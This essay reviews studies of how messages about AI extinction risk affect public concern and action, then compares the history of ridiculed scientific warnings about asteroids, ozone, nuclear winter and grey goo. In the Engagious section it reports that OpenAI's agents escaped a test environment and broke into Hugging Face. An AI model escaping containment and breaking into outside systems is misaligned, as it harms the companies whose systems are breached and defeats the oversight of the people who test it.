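In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

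On average, jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

The method can't support such a strong conclusion. Respondents had to choose a worst message each time they chose a best one, so the survey would rank the six themes from first to last whether all of them moved people to act or none did. The survey had no control group, so it didn't measure the effect of any message.

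This is why the result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. They compared people who saw extinction headlines with people who saw none, and measured what they thought AI could do. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to compare messages and say which ones would make them act. Suppose that 4% of people would sign a petition without any message, 6% after reading about extinction and 10% after reading about jobs. An experiment with a control group would find that the extinction message works, while a ranking would put it below the one about jobs. The two studies agree where they overlap, since Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

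The themes also separate two kinds of catastrophic claim. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The other kind did badly in the three wordings tested. Wording can matter a great deal. A single message about AI having been "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, whose other two messages were about average.

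People may also be wrong about what would move them. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their job as a reason for political action, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Ruth could sincerely choose the message about jobs, then respond to it by signing up for an accounting course instead of taking political action.

A better test would measure what people do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions in an experiment with 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians, but the experiment was about automation and jobs. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their early outcomes, but dropped it from the third experiment and report no result for it in the main article.

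The closest test of messages about extinction comes from Britain. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies social movements, sought money for experiments on AI messages in Britain and the United States. According to a second-hand summary, its British trial in March 2026 randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

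The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm's strength relative to the strongest. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it moved only 14% of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which harm persuaded them. Extinction also came last in a second country and with a different method, so its low rank in the American survey is less likely to be an accident of wording. The order of the other themes is less certain. Jobs came first in the American survey but well behind environmental harm in Britain, where the comparison included a theme that the Americans weren't shown.

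### An evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 gave people much more argument than headlines and one-line messages do. About 180 people attended the event, which was on Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin reported the results of anonymous surveys from before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

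Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They were told to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded.

The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. If the middle respondent moves from the first of these ranges to the second, the median rises by 20 points, even if most people haven't moved. In the survey, 61% chose the same range both times, 33% moved up and 7% moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

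Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This would make sense if the event gave newcomers arguments that experts already knew, but both groups were very small.

There was no control group, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to a warning may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously. The audience may also have influenced them, because spending an hour among strangers who take extinction seriously shows people that others find the worry reasonable. The surveys can't separate that influence from the effect of what people learned about AI. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*,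 an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, has a similar weakness because it gave every participant the same material and compared their answers before and after.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question about probability in a 2023 survey. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are already interested, and many were already worried. The event is some evidence that an hour of argument can raise agreement among such people, but little evidence of how it would affect someone like Ruth, who wouldn't have gone.

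### Whether to open with extinction

People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about whether to begin their warnings with the worst outcome. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that extinction is possible but think most people can't engage with it, for three reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress feel unreal. And people respond best to information they can relate to their own lives, but nothing in anyone's life resembles an AI takeover.

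Some would rather start with harms that people already care about. If parents worried about chatbots demand safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, the same rules could later reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this to how separate campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as a movement for "the environment". They admit that it might not work, because politicians could offer parental controls and stop there.

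Those on the other side, including Soares, think that people who fear extinction should say so, because listeners notice when a speaker is holding back. They can also argue that someone who has heard only about lost jobs has no reason to want AI development halted, and may be content with retraining schemes. If the danger is as great and as near as Soares believes, a campaign that puts off talking about extinction could raise it too late.

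A third group would like both sides to talk less about extinction. They think the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong and that repeating them helps AI companies advertise how powerful their products are. One participant in an online discussion of campaign strategy said he would stay out of any movement devoted solely to extinction but would join one about visible harms. Campaigners who open with extinction could therefore lose some allies, whatever the effect on the wider public.

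The experiments support parts of each position. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the fear that warnings about extinction crowd out concern about present harms. The ranking and the British trial support starting with something closer to people's own lives if the aim is to get them to act. But the death-anxiety explanation looks weak. Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for it in the case of AI, and in the Oxford experiment the frightening article made people less likely to dismiss the risk. Hou and colleagues' readers didn't avoid the subject either. Of the 100 who received the alarming articles, 97 passed the reading test, compared with about 90% in the other groups, though the tests covered different texts and everyone was paid to read.

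Trippenbach and colleagues also argue from history. By late 2025, three years of prominent warnings about extinction had produced no mass movement. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. They also address a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, so they could imagine nuclear war in a way that people could not imagine an AI takeover.

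That suggests a real incident could do for AI what Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons, on a much smaller scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, the consultancy Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In these "dial tests", participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

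Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that speakers begin with jobs, children and data centres, then move on to the Hugging Face break-in, then raise catastrophe, and finish with specific rules. Engagious had expected present concerns to make the claim about catastrophe more credible, but in the first round of tests they weren't enough. Participants found catastrophe plausible only in the second round, once the script included the break-in. Most of them hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

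However, the second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, and its summary gives no numbers for the size of the groups or the effect. No group heard the same points with extinction first, and none of the other experiments varied the order either, so the effect of order, which is the main question in the dispute, remains untested.

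In the first round, Engagious also found that people supported all six proposed rules, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds in a proper sample, a campaign for those rules wouldn't need to convince anyone that humanity might die out, though a campaign to stop AI development probably would.

### Executives as messengers

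In its first round, Engagious tried to make catastrophe plausible by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script added the break-in and dropped the three men, so it could have done better because the example was stronger, because it no longer relied on messengers whom conservatives distrusted, or both.

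An executive who says his own product might kill everyone seems to be speaking against his interests, which usually makes a person more believable. But the warning also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors and customers. Hoes and Gilardi cite critics who say that talk of extinction suits technology companies. A listener who agrees with those critics can mistake a sincere warning for advertising.

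Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. Such distrust doesn't necessarily make a warning less effective. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may doubt everything Altman says about AI's benefits but still believe his warnings about its dangers.

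To measure how much the messenger matters, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the speaker. One preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in 2025 varied the speaker, attributing claims about AI's environmental effects to either a scientist or a journalist. A scientist's authority might count for more on that topic than on extinction, because scientists can measure the electricity a data centre uses, but they disagree about the risk of extinction and nobody can measure it.

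### Which studies changed a norm

In experiments on climate change, researchers have told people how many others share their view and then looked for a change. None of the studies here did this with the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

| Study | What differed | Whether it changed a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about extinction, present harms or benefits | No, only content |
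| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain descriptions, plus a set of alarming articles | No, only content |
| Oxford experiment | A frightening, hopeful or mixed article | No, only content and tone |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* | One victim or statistics | No, only content |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and style of 18 messages | Some messages cited consensus or other people's behaviour, but nobody measured their effect on beliefs |
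| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Nothing, since everyone attended the same event | Not on purpose, though the audience may have conveyed one |
| Engagious | Executives' warnings, then a real break-in | Partly, since the first script said what three executives believed |

Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to testing a norm deliberately. Some of their messages appealed to consensus or used social proof, pointing to what other people think or do. For jobs and children, these did worse than messages that simply described a risk. At first sight, that suggests norms matter less than content.

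But asking people which message would move them is a poor way to detect the influence of other people, as the smoke-filled room experiment showed. A respondent may pass over "most Americans agree" because she doesn't want to be someone who follows the crowd. The survey also asked about petitions and letters to representatives, but a norm might have more effect on whether people talk about AI risk. Ruth could rank the consensus message last of the four and still find it a little easier to mention AI at lunch the next day.

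## How earlier warnings gained or lost respectability

The experiments on messages lasted minutes, or at most an evening, but a warning can take decades to become respectable, so the only evidence on such slow changes is historical. Four scientific warnings from the late twentieth century are worth comparing because people laughed at all of them. The dangers of asteroids and of a thinning ozone layer became routine concerns for governments. The nuclear winter warning made front pages and then lost most of its audience, and the fear that tiny self-copying machines would devour the planet became an embarrassment to the field it came from. None of the four is about AI, so they offer only analogies to the catastrophic AI risk claim.

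A warning is respectable when scientists, officials and journalists can repeat it and act on it without losing standing. Respectability depends on injunctive norms (what people believe others approve of) and on how normal the warning seems, so a false warning can gain it as easily as a true one. We can better understand how a warning became respectable by asking which came first: evidence, a striking event, an institution's backing, or the reputation of the people who gave it.

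### Asteroids and the giggle factor

In 1941, the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson described the danger of an asteroid a few miles wide hitting the Earth. Other scientists made the same point in 1949 and 1957, and almost nobody noticed, according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Chapman, a planetary scientist who took part in much of what he describes. In the late 1960s, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid on a collision course, but nobody followed up on the work.

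Space travel brought better evidence. Probes photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and rocks from the Moon let scientists date its craters and estimate how often large objects strike. In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. A year later, NASA held a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, where scientists estimated the danger that impacts pose to people.

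Many geologists and palaeontologists scoffed at the Alvarez hypothesis. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), a historian's account, describes how nineteenth-century geologists had driven out "catastrophists", whose ideas had roots in the story of Noah's Flood. To some of their successors, the asteroid hypothesis looked like a return to the Flood story. Geologists who were proud that their profession explained the world through slow change had a reason to resist the hypothesis apart from any gaps in the evidence.

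Worrying about a future asteroid impact didn't become respectable when people accepted that one had killed the dinosaurs. In 1988, the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a summary that Chapman and his colleague David Morrison had submitted about the present danger. One concern was that the subject would distort rational discussion of the past. After an appeal, the two were allowed a poster but not a talk. In The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, remembers a similar reaction, which astronomers called the giggle factor: "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'"

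Some of the people who took the danger from asteroids seriously made it easier to ridicule. Comedians were already mocking Vice President Dan Quayle, and when he expressed concern about asteroids, columnists mocked him for that too. In 1992, weapons scientists including Edward Teller, who championed missile defence in space, discussed ways to destroy asteroids at a workshop in Los Alamos that was closed to the press. Journalists suspected that the weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War and that astronomers wanted money for telescopes.

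By then, a committee of the US House of Representatives had already directed NASA, in 1990, to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. The committee's reason was that the chance of an impact was extremely small but the consequences would be extremely large. Chapman gives much of the credit to one committee staff member, Terry Dawson, and to lobbying by aerospace engineers.

The first study led to the Spaceguard report of 1992. It proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. They would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometre within 25 years. One chapter, *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, gave a chance of very roughly 1 in 10,000 that an object big enough to destroy crops worldwide would strike during our lifetimes. When a psychologist polled the public in early 1993, only 25% had heard of the danger. The House had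 therefore acted before most people had a view of the subject or of what others thought about it.

NASA did little with the proposal, printing a minimal number of copies of the report and issuing no press release. Chapman blames the giggle factor and the quarrel over Teller's ideas, but also reports that the responsible official saw the search as competing with the basic science he preferred. Competition for a fixed budget could explain the official's resistance even if he took the proposal seriously.

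In July 1994, the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. The collision made headlines for a week. Chapman thinks it turned the danger from a theoretical curiosity into a real possibility in the public mind. It made an impact easier for people to picture, but astronomers learned little from it about the odds for the Earth, because Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often. Estimates of the number of dangerous asteroids were already solid by 1990 and not very different from those of earlier decades.

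Funding came more slowly. The Planetary Report, a magazine for space enthusiasts, says that Congress told NASA in 1994 to find 90% of objects wider than a kilometre within a decade. In Chapman's more detailed account, Congress only asked for a plan, which NASA delivered in August 1995 while advising against starting because of the cost. Dawson had left after Republicans took control of the House, and Congress held no hearing on the plan.

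Congress returned to the subject in 1998, after astronomers announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit the Earth in 2028. The astronomers withdrew the warning a day later and lost some credibility, but the mistake also led to a hearing at which members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger. NASA promised to roughly double its spending on the search, and two Hollywood films about impacts came out that summer.

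Two years later, *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* in the Los Angeles Times reported that astronomers were still complaining about the giggle factor. By 2002 the search had passed the halfway mark, according to congressional testimony published by SpaceRef (2002). The witness recalled that ten years earlier the work had had very little support outside the committee he was addressing. So the search could make progress without the laughter stopping first, although the laughter may well have delayed it.

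### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators because they were cheap, non-toxic and seemed to react with nothing. In 1973, the two chemists calculated that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom could then destroy as many as 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. When Rowland's wife asked one night about his work, he told her it was going very well, then added, "It just means, I think, the end of the world," according to *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 profile of him in the Los Angeles Times.

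Their paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974 and attracted little attention until September, when they held a press conference and called for a ban. Industry responded harshly. Greenpeace (1997), which campaigned against CFCs, quotes the chair of DuPont, the largest manufacturer, calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine in July 1975. The head of another company complained to the chancellor of Rowland's university, according to History of Information, a reference website. In 1977, the president of an aerosol firm suggested that the Soviet secret service had orchestrated the criticism of CFCs.

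Scientists were more cautious than hostile. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that few took the warning seriously enough to support it publicly. Yet other researchers cited the paper behind the warning 67 times in 1975 alone. Many were evidently working on the question without publicly endorsing the answer. Researchers also cite papers they doubt, so the count can't show how many privately agreed.

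The CFC industry made objections that scientists could test one at a time. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) lists three: nobody had proved that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they released chlorine there, or that the chlorine destroyed ozone. By 1976, scientists had tested and answered all three. That September, the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, concluded that CFCs seriously threatened the ozone layer.

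In 1978, the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for 55% of the country's CFC output two years earlier. The ban was easier to accept because much of the industry had already switched to other propellants. The household products company SC Johnson had made the switch and advertised against its competitors' CFCs, and almost every American company followed.

The warning had its first major success seven years before anyone announced a hole in the ozone layer. Governments also agreed on the Vienna Convention before the announcement, in March 1985, and British scientists didn't report the Antarctic hole until May. Japanese scientists had published measurements of the same loss a year earlier, but they didn't grasp the importance of the measurements, and nobody drew policymakers' attention to them. Short accounts can hide the fact that the convention came before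 the announcement. UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, says the discovery of the hole galvanised public support for regulation, which it says came with the convention.

The ozone hole sped up action on CFCs. Joseph Farman, one of the British scientists, quickly organised news conferences and blamed CFCs, although Andersen and colleagues note that nobody had yet proved the cause. NASA supplied images that newspapers could print. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which began to limit CFCs. DuPont did not promise to stop making them until March 1988, after a NASA report showed that ozone over the United States had fallen by 2.3% since 1969.

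Cost may explain as much of this as the ozone hole does. In 1987, experts working for the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that substitutes for CFCs would cost three to five times as much to produce. But CFCs sold for less than $2 a kilogram, and the experts thought companies could save money by recycling what they had, so companies could afford to accept the science.

Rowland's reputation took longer to recover than his warning did. The National Academy elected him a member in 1978, and he later won some of the country's top chemistry prizes. But over the next decade, government and industry panels rarely invited him. A lobbyist for companies that made and used CFCs asked whether being an advocate had affected his scientific judgment. In March 1988, within days of the NASA report, a television programme dropped him from a discussion after a DuPont manager objected to the line-up.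 He and Molina shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

That history suggests that people can accept a warning without respecting the person who gave it. Governments banned CFCs in spray cans and signed a treaty while many officials still treated Rowland as a nuisance. According to the lobbyist, Rowland's offence was campaigning. Other scientists could repeat his conclusions without being treated the same way, and the National Academy's committees did.

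### Nuclear winter

Scientists had wondered since the 1950s whether a nuclear war could change the climate. According to the American Institute of Physics, the US Weather Bureau thought in 1956 that the dust might conceivably start an ice age, but it didn't publicise the study. A National Academy panel that had concentrated on dust concluded in 1975 that the effects would probably stay within the climate's normal range. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires would also produce enormous amounts of smoke.

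Five other scientists then calculated the effects of smoke from burning cities and concluded that it would block sunlight and cause months or even years of severe cold, which they called nuclear winter. Their paper is known as TTAPS, after the last initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan.

Sagan, an astronomer already famous for explaining science to the public, announced the danger before the TTAPS paper came out. His article, *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), ran in the Sunday magazine *Parade* in October 1983, and *Science* published the paper in December. *Parade* claimed 50 million readers, according to the Independent Institute, whose account is critical of Sagan. The article also discussed policy, pointing out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, so the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter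 each other. Soon afterwards, Sagan proposed cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons, as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports.

Because the scientists openly wanted disarmament, its opponents had a reason to look for mistakes, and the early work had real weaknesses. The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land and left out the heat that oceans store. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued from more detailed studies that the result would be closer to a "nuclear fall" than a winter. That would still have been ruinous, but far milder than the cold described in headlines, which would have extinguished life.

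In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) told readers of the *Wall Street Journal* that November that the theory was dead. He opened with Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than others. That was a fair criticism of Sagan's confidence, but it didn't show that nuclear war would not affect the climate. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (VVattsUpWithThat, 2016), a hostile blog post, collects harsher verdicts, including one from a journalist who ranked the theory among the great "science fictions of the Reagan era". It gives them with little context, so they are better evidence of the ridicule than of what most scientists thought.

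Sagan's fame both helped and hurt the nuclear winter theory. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned World About Nuclear Winter* describes how the director of the NASA centre where three of the five scientists worked was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration. Sagan talked him out of his objections. But the public came to associate the theory with Sagan alone, so people who doubted him could easily come to doubt the theory too.

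President Reagan told an interviewer in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later called the research "a great stimulus" to act. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) quotes both men and concludes that the theory helped to end the arms race. Toon co-wrote the article, so this conclusion is partly his judgment of his own work. The American Institute of Physics concludes more cautiously that the warnings probably influenced some policymakers. Gorbachev was also speaking years afterwards, and a leader who wants to cut weapons for other reasons will still welcome a scientific argument for doing so.

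Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped for a decade and a half after about 1990. Judging by the dates, the end of the Cold War is a more likely cause than ridicule. Papers kept appearing for several years after Seitz declared the theory dead, and they became rare at about the time superpower tensions eased. Newspapers may have lost interest sooner than researchers did.

The subject was still hard to fund when research resumed. Robock and colleagues report that the US departments responsible for nuclear weapons, defence and homeland security did not fund their work on some of the remaining questions, and that the usual science agencies found the topic "too radioactive". The Open Philanthropy Project began funding the work after a chance telephone call in 2017.

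Newer models include the oceans and the full height of the stratosphere. In the largest war Robock and colleagues describe, more than 5 billion people out of 6.7 billion would have no food by the end of the second year. That estimate assumes a certain amount of smoke and no international food trade, and it comes from scientists who have long warned of the danger. If it is even roughly right, nuclear winter was least discussed while the danger was still real. The theory has since regained some standing. Ichimasa (2023), for example, re-examines the research for a Japanese defence institute in *Reassessing the "Nuclear Winter" Theory*.

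### Grey goo

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines too small to see that could build almost anything by moving molecules into place. He called them assemblers. If they could also copy themselves, a runaway population might consume everything around it, a scenario people came to call grey goo. He warned about AI alongside assemblers. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, quotes Drexler's book: "Replicating assemblers and thinking machines pose basic threats to people".

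At first, Drexler's ideas attracted scientists to the field. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1996, wrote that reading Drexler's book in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. Fears about the technology then spread. Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, wrote a gloomy essay for *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton published a thriller about the danger in 2002. Phillips (2003), in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, asked whether scare stories would stifle nanotechnology early in its development. By then Smalley was a leading advocate of the US government's research programme and had begun to argue publicly that assemblers could not exist.

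In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley had claimed that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. Like an enzyme, it would bring whole molecules together in the right position and let them react.

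Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler's machines would work without water, by holding molecules so precisely that most unwanted reactions couldn't happen. In his last letter, Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably. Neither man had an assembler to test, so the exchange ended without agreement.

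Smalley closed with a different complaint, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren and read 30 of their essays. Nearly half the essays assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. Baum adds that Smalley thought talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

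The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, complained that his kind of nanotechnology received no direct funding out of billions of dollars, and that none of the two dozen talks at the government programme's 2003 conference discussed it. The institute had an obvious interest in making this complaint. The New Atlantis, a policy journal, wrote that politicians who voted for the money thought they were paying for Drexler's vision. If both are right, the field benefited from his promises while distancing itself from him and his warnings.

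This looks like an injunctive norm, since a chemist who discussed assemblers risked being associated with a scare that might lose the field its funding. But Smalley also thought the chemistry was impossible, and a programme has good reason not to fund something impossible. An independent scientific review, which Drexler repeatedly called for, could have helped show which of these two reasons mattered more.

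Drexler later gave up grey goo, the most frightening version of his warning. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he explains that he and a colleague had found a simpler way to manufacture things, using machines that don't copy themselves, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. He still thought advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns, and he complained that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from them. Grey goo therefore lost its standing partly because of ridicule and partly because Drexler himself found a good argument against it.

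### What the lasting warnings had in common

| | Asteroids | Ozone | Nuclear winter | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official action on the danger | House directive, 1990 | US ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | None clearly due to the warning | None |
| Event that people could watch | Comet hitting Jupiter, 1994 | Antarctic hole, 1985 | None | None |
| How far scientists could test it | They could count asteroids | They could test each step | Only in parts, such as smoke from large fires | Nobody had built an assembler |
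| What the warning asked for | $50 million of telescopes, plus running costs | Replacing one family of chemicals | Cutting arsenals below 1,000 weapons | Safeguards for an unbuilt technology |

All four warnings met with plenty of ridicule, so ridicule doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Having a famous advocate doesn't either. Sagan wrote about asteroids in *Parade* after the Los Alamos workshop of 1992, as he had earlier about nuclear winter, and the asteroid warning later became routine. But Congress had already acted by the time he took up the subject, so the asteroid warning depended on him far less than the nuclear winter warning had.

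The two warnings that lasted were easier to test, had an event people could watch, and asked for something fairly cheap. Because these advantages came together, we can't tell from four cases which of them mattered. A visible event may make a worry seem normal, or officials may simply agree to cheap precautions and find reasons to laugh at expensive ones.

American officials acted on ozone seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, and on asteroids four years before a comet hit Jupiter. In both cases, a small group of scientists had persuaded an official body while many other people were indifferent or amused. This fits Grace's view that people often begin to respond to a danger without waiting for an alarm. The discovery of the hole and the comet's impact later helped to expand those first responses.

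Early publicity may do little harm to a warning that holds up. Rowland and Molina called for a ban only three months after publishing their paper, when nobody had tested the theory in the stratosphere, and later tests supported their calculation. Sagan also took nuclear winter to the public before other scientists had checked the work, but its most extreme predictions soon looked doubtful, which may explain its failure better than the early publicity does.

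### The warnings nobody remembers

Chapman knows about Watson's 1941 remarks because asteroids later became a subject with a history. Otherwise, the remarks would probably still be unread in an old book. Other scientists may have written equally good warnings about dangers that nobody has followed up, and many more must have written bad ones that their colleagues forgot within a year, but historians would find little trace of either.

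Selection bias can badly distort the apparent odds that a ridiculed warning will become respectable. Suppose people ridicule 100 warnings, and 10 later become respectable. Historians write about those 10, and about 10 of the other 90 that involved a celebrity or a dramatic quarrel. Anyone who reads those histories will think that half of all ridiculed warnings become respectable, when only one in ten does. Comparing two successes with two failures has the same defect, because someone chose the number of each. A fairer study would take every danger that scientists raised in one journal in, say, 1975, and track what became of each.

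Even a fair sample wouldn't show that norms made the difference. As evidence of a danger accumulates, more people find it convincing and fewer ridicule it, so a warning can become respectable without its respectability having caused anything. Norms would matter in their own right if respectability changed while the evidence stayed the same, or if the evidence changed while respectability stayed the same. The comet that hit Jupiter is close to the first case, since it made asteroids a serious subject while barely changing the odds of an impact on Earth. But a person who watched Jupiter through a telescope may have become more worried because an impact was now easy to imagine, regardless of what other people thought.

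Participants' memories can also make social pressure look more important than it was. NASA never released a report on the 1981 Snowmass workshop, although its members had drafted 90 pages. Chapman later interviewed the chairman, several members and the NASA official responsible, and concluded that the chairman had taken on too much work and never finished the report. Some people had suspected that the agency buried it because it discussed using nuclear weapons against asteroids.

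## How AI catastrophe became a mainstream worry

Officials acted on the danger from asteroids about half a century after Fletcher Watson's remarks about it. The delay was even longer for the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. In December 2026, an American senator demanded in the Senate that superintelligence be banned. People who made the claim gained standing in two bursts, in the first half of 2023 and in September 2026.

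### Small circles

In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that later became MIRI, and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. During the 2000s, people who worried that AI could cause human extinction mostly discussed it on mailing lists, blogs and forums. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the intellectual roots of AI safety research to a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky and a 2014 book by Bostrom.

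Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions for *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe several overlapping groups that formed around these ideas from the early 2000s. One was effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book and finds the forums. She takes a job at an AI company and spends her free time reading safety papers that other members have posted.

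The norms around that student are the reverse of those in Ruth's office. Her friends worry about extinction and think well of her for working on it, so she would need more courage to dismiss the risk than to worry about it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Ahmed and colleagues' finding that close-knit networks and shared jargon gave the community influence, but that it relied heavily on trust and reputation, and its members risked all thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that by building their own institutions, these researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A community like this can sustain a ridiculed idea for years, whether or not it is right.

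### A bestseller and a joke about Mars

In his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people might pursue its goals at their expense. Elon Musk recommended the book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, and some AI researchers were scornful. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

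In his joke about overcrowding on Mars, Ng was arguing that the danger from AI was remote, not that it was impossible. Nobody has landed on Mars, so anyone who worked on overcrowding there would be neglecting more urgent problems and would know too little about the future colony to help. But a young researcher who heard the joke would also have learned how a senior figure in the field reacted to the subject.

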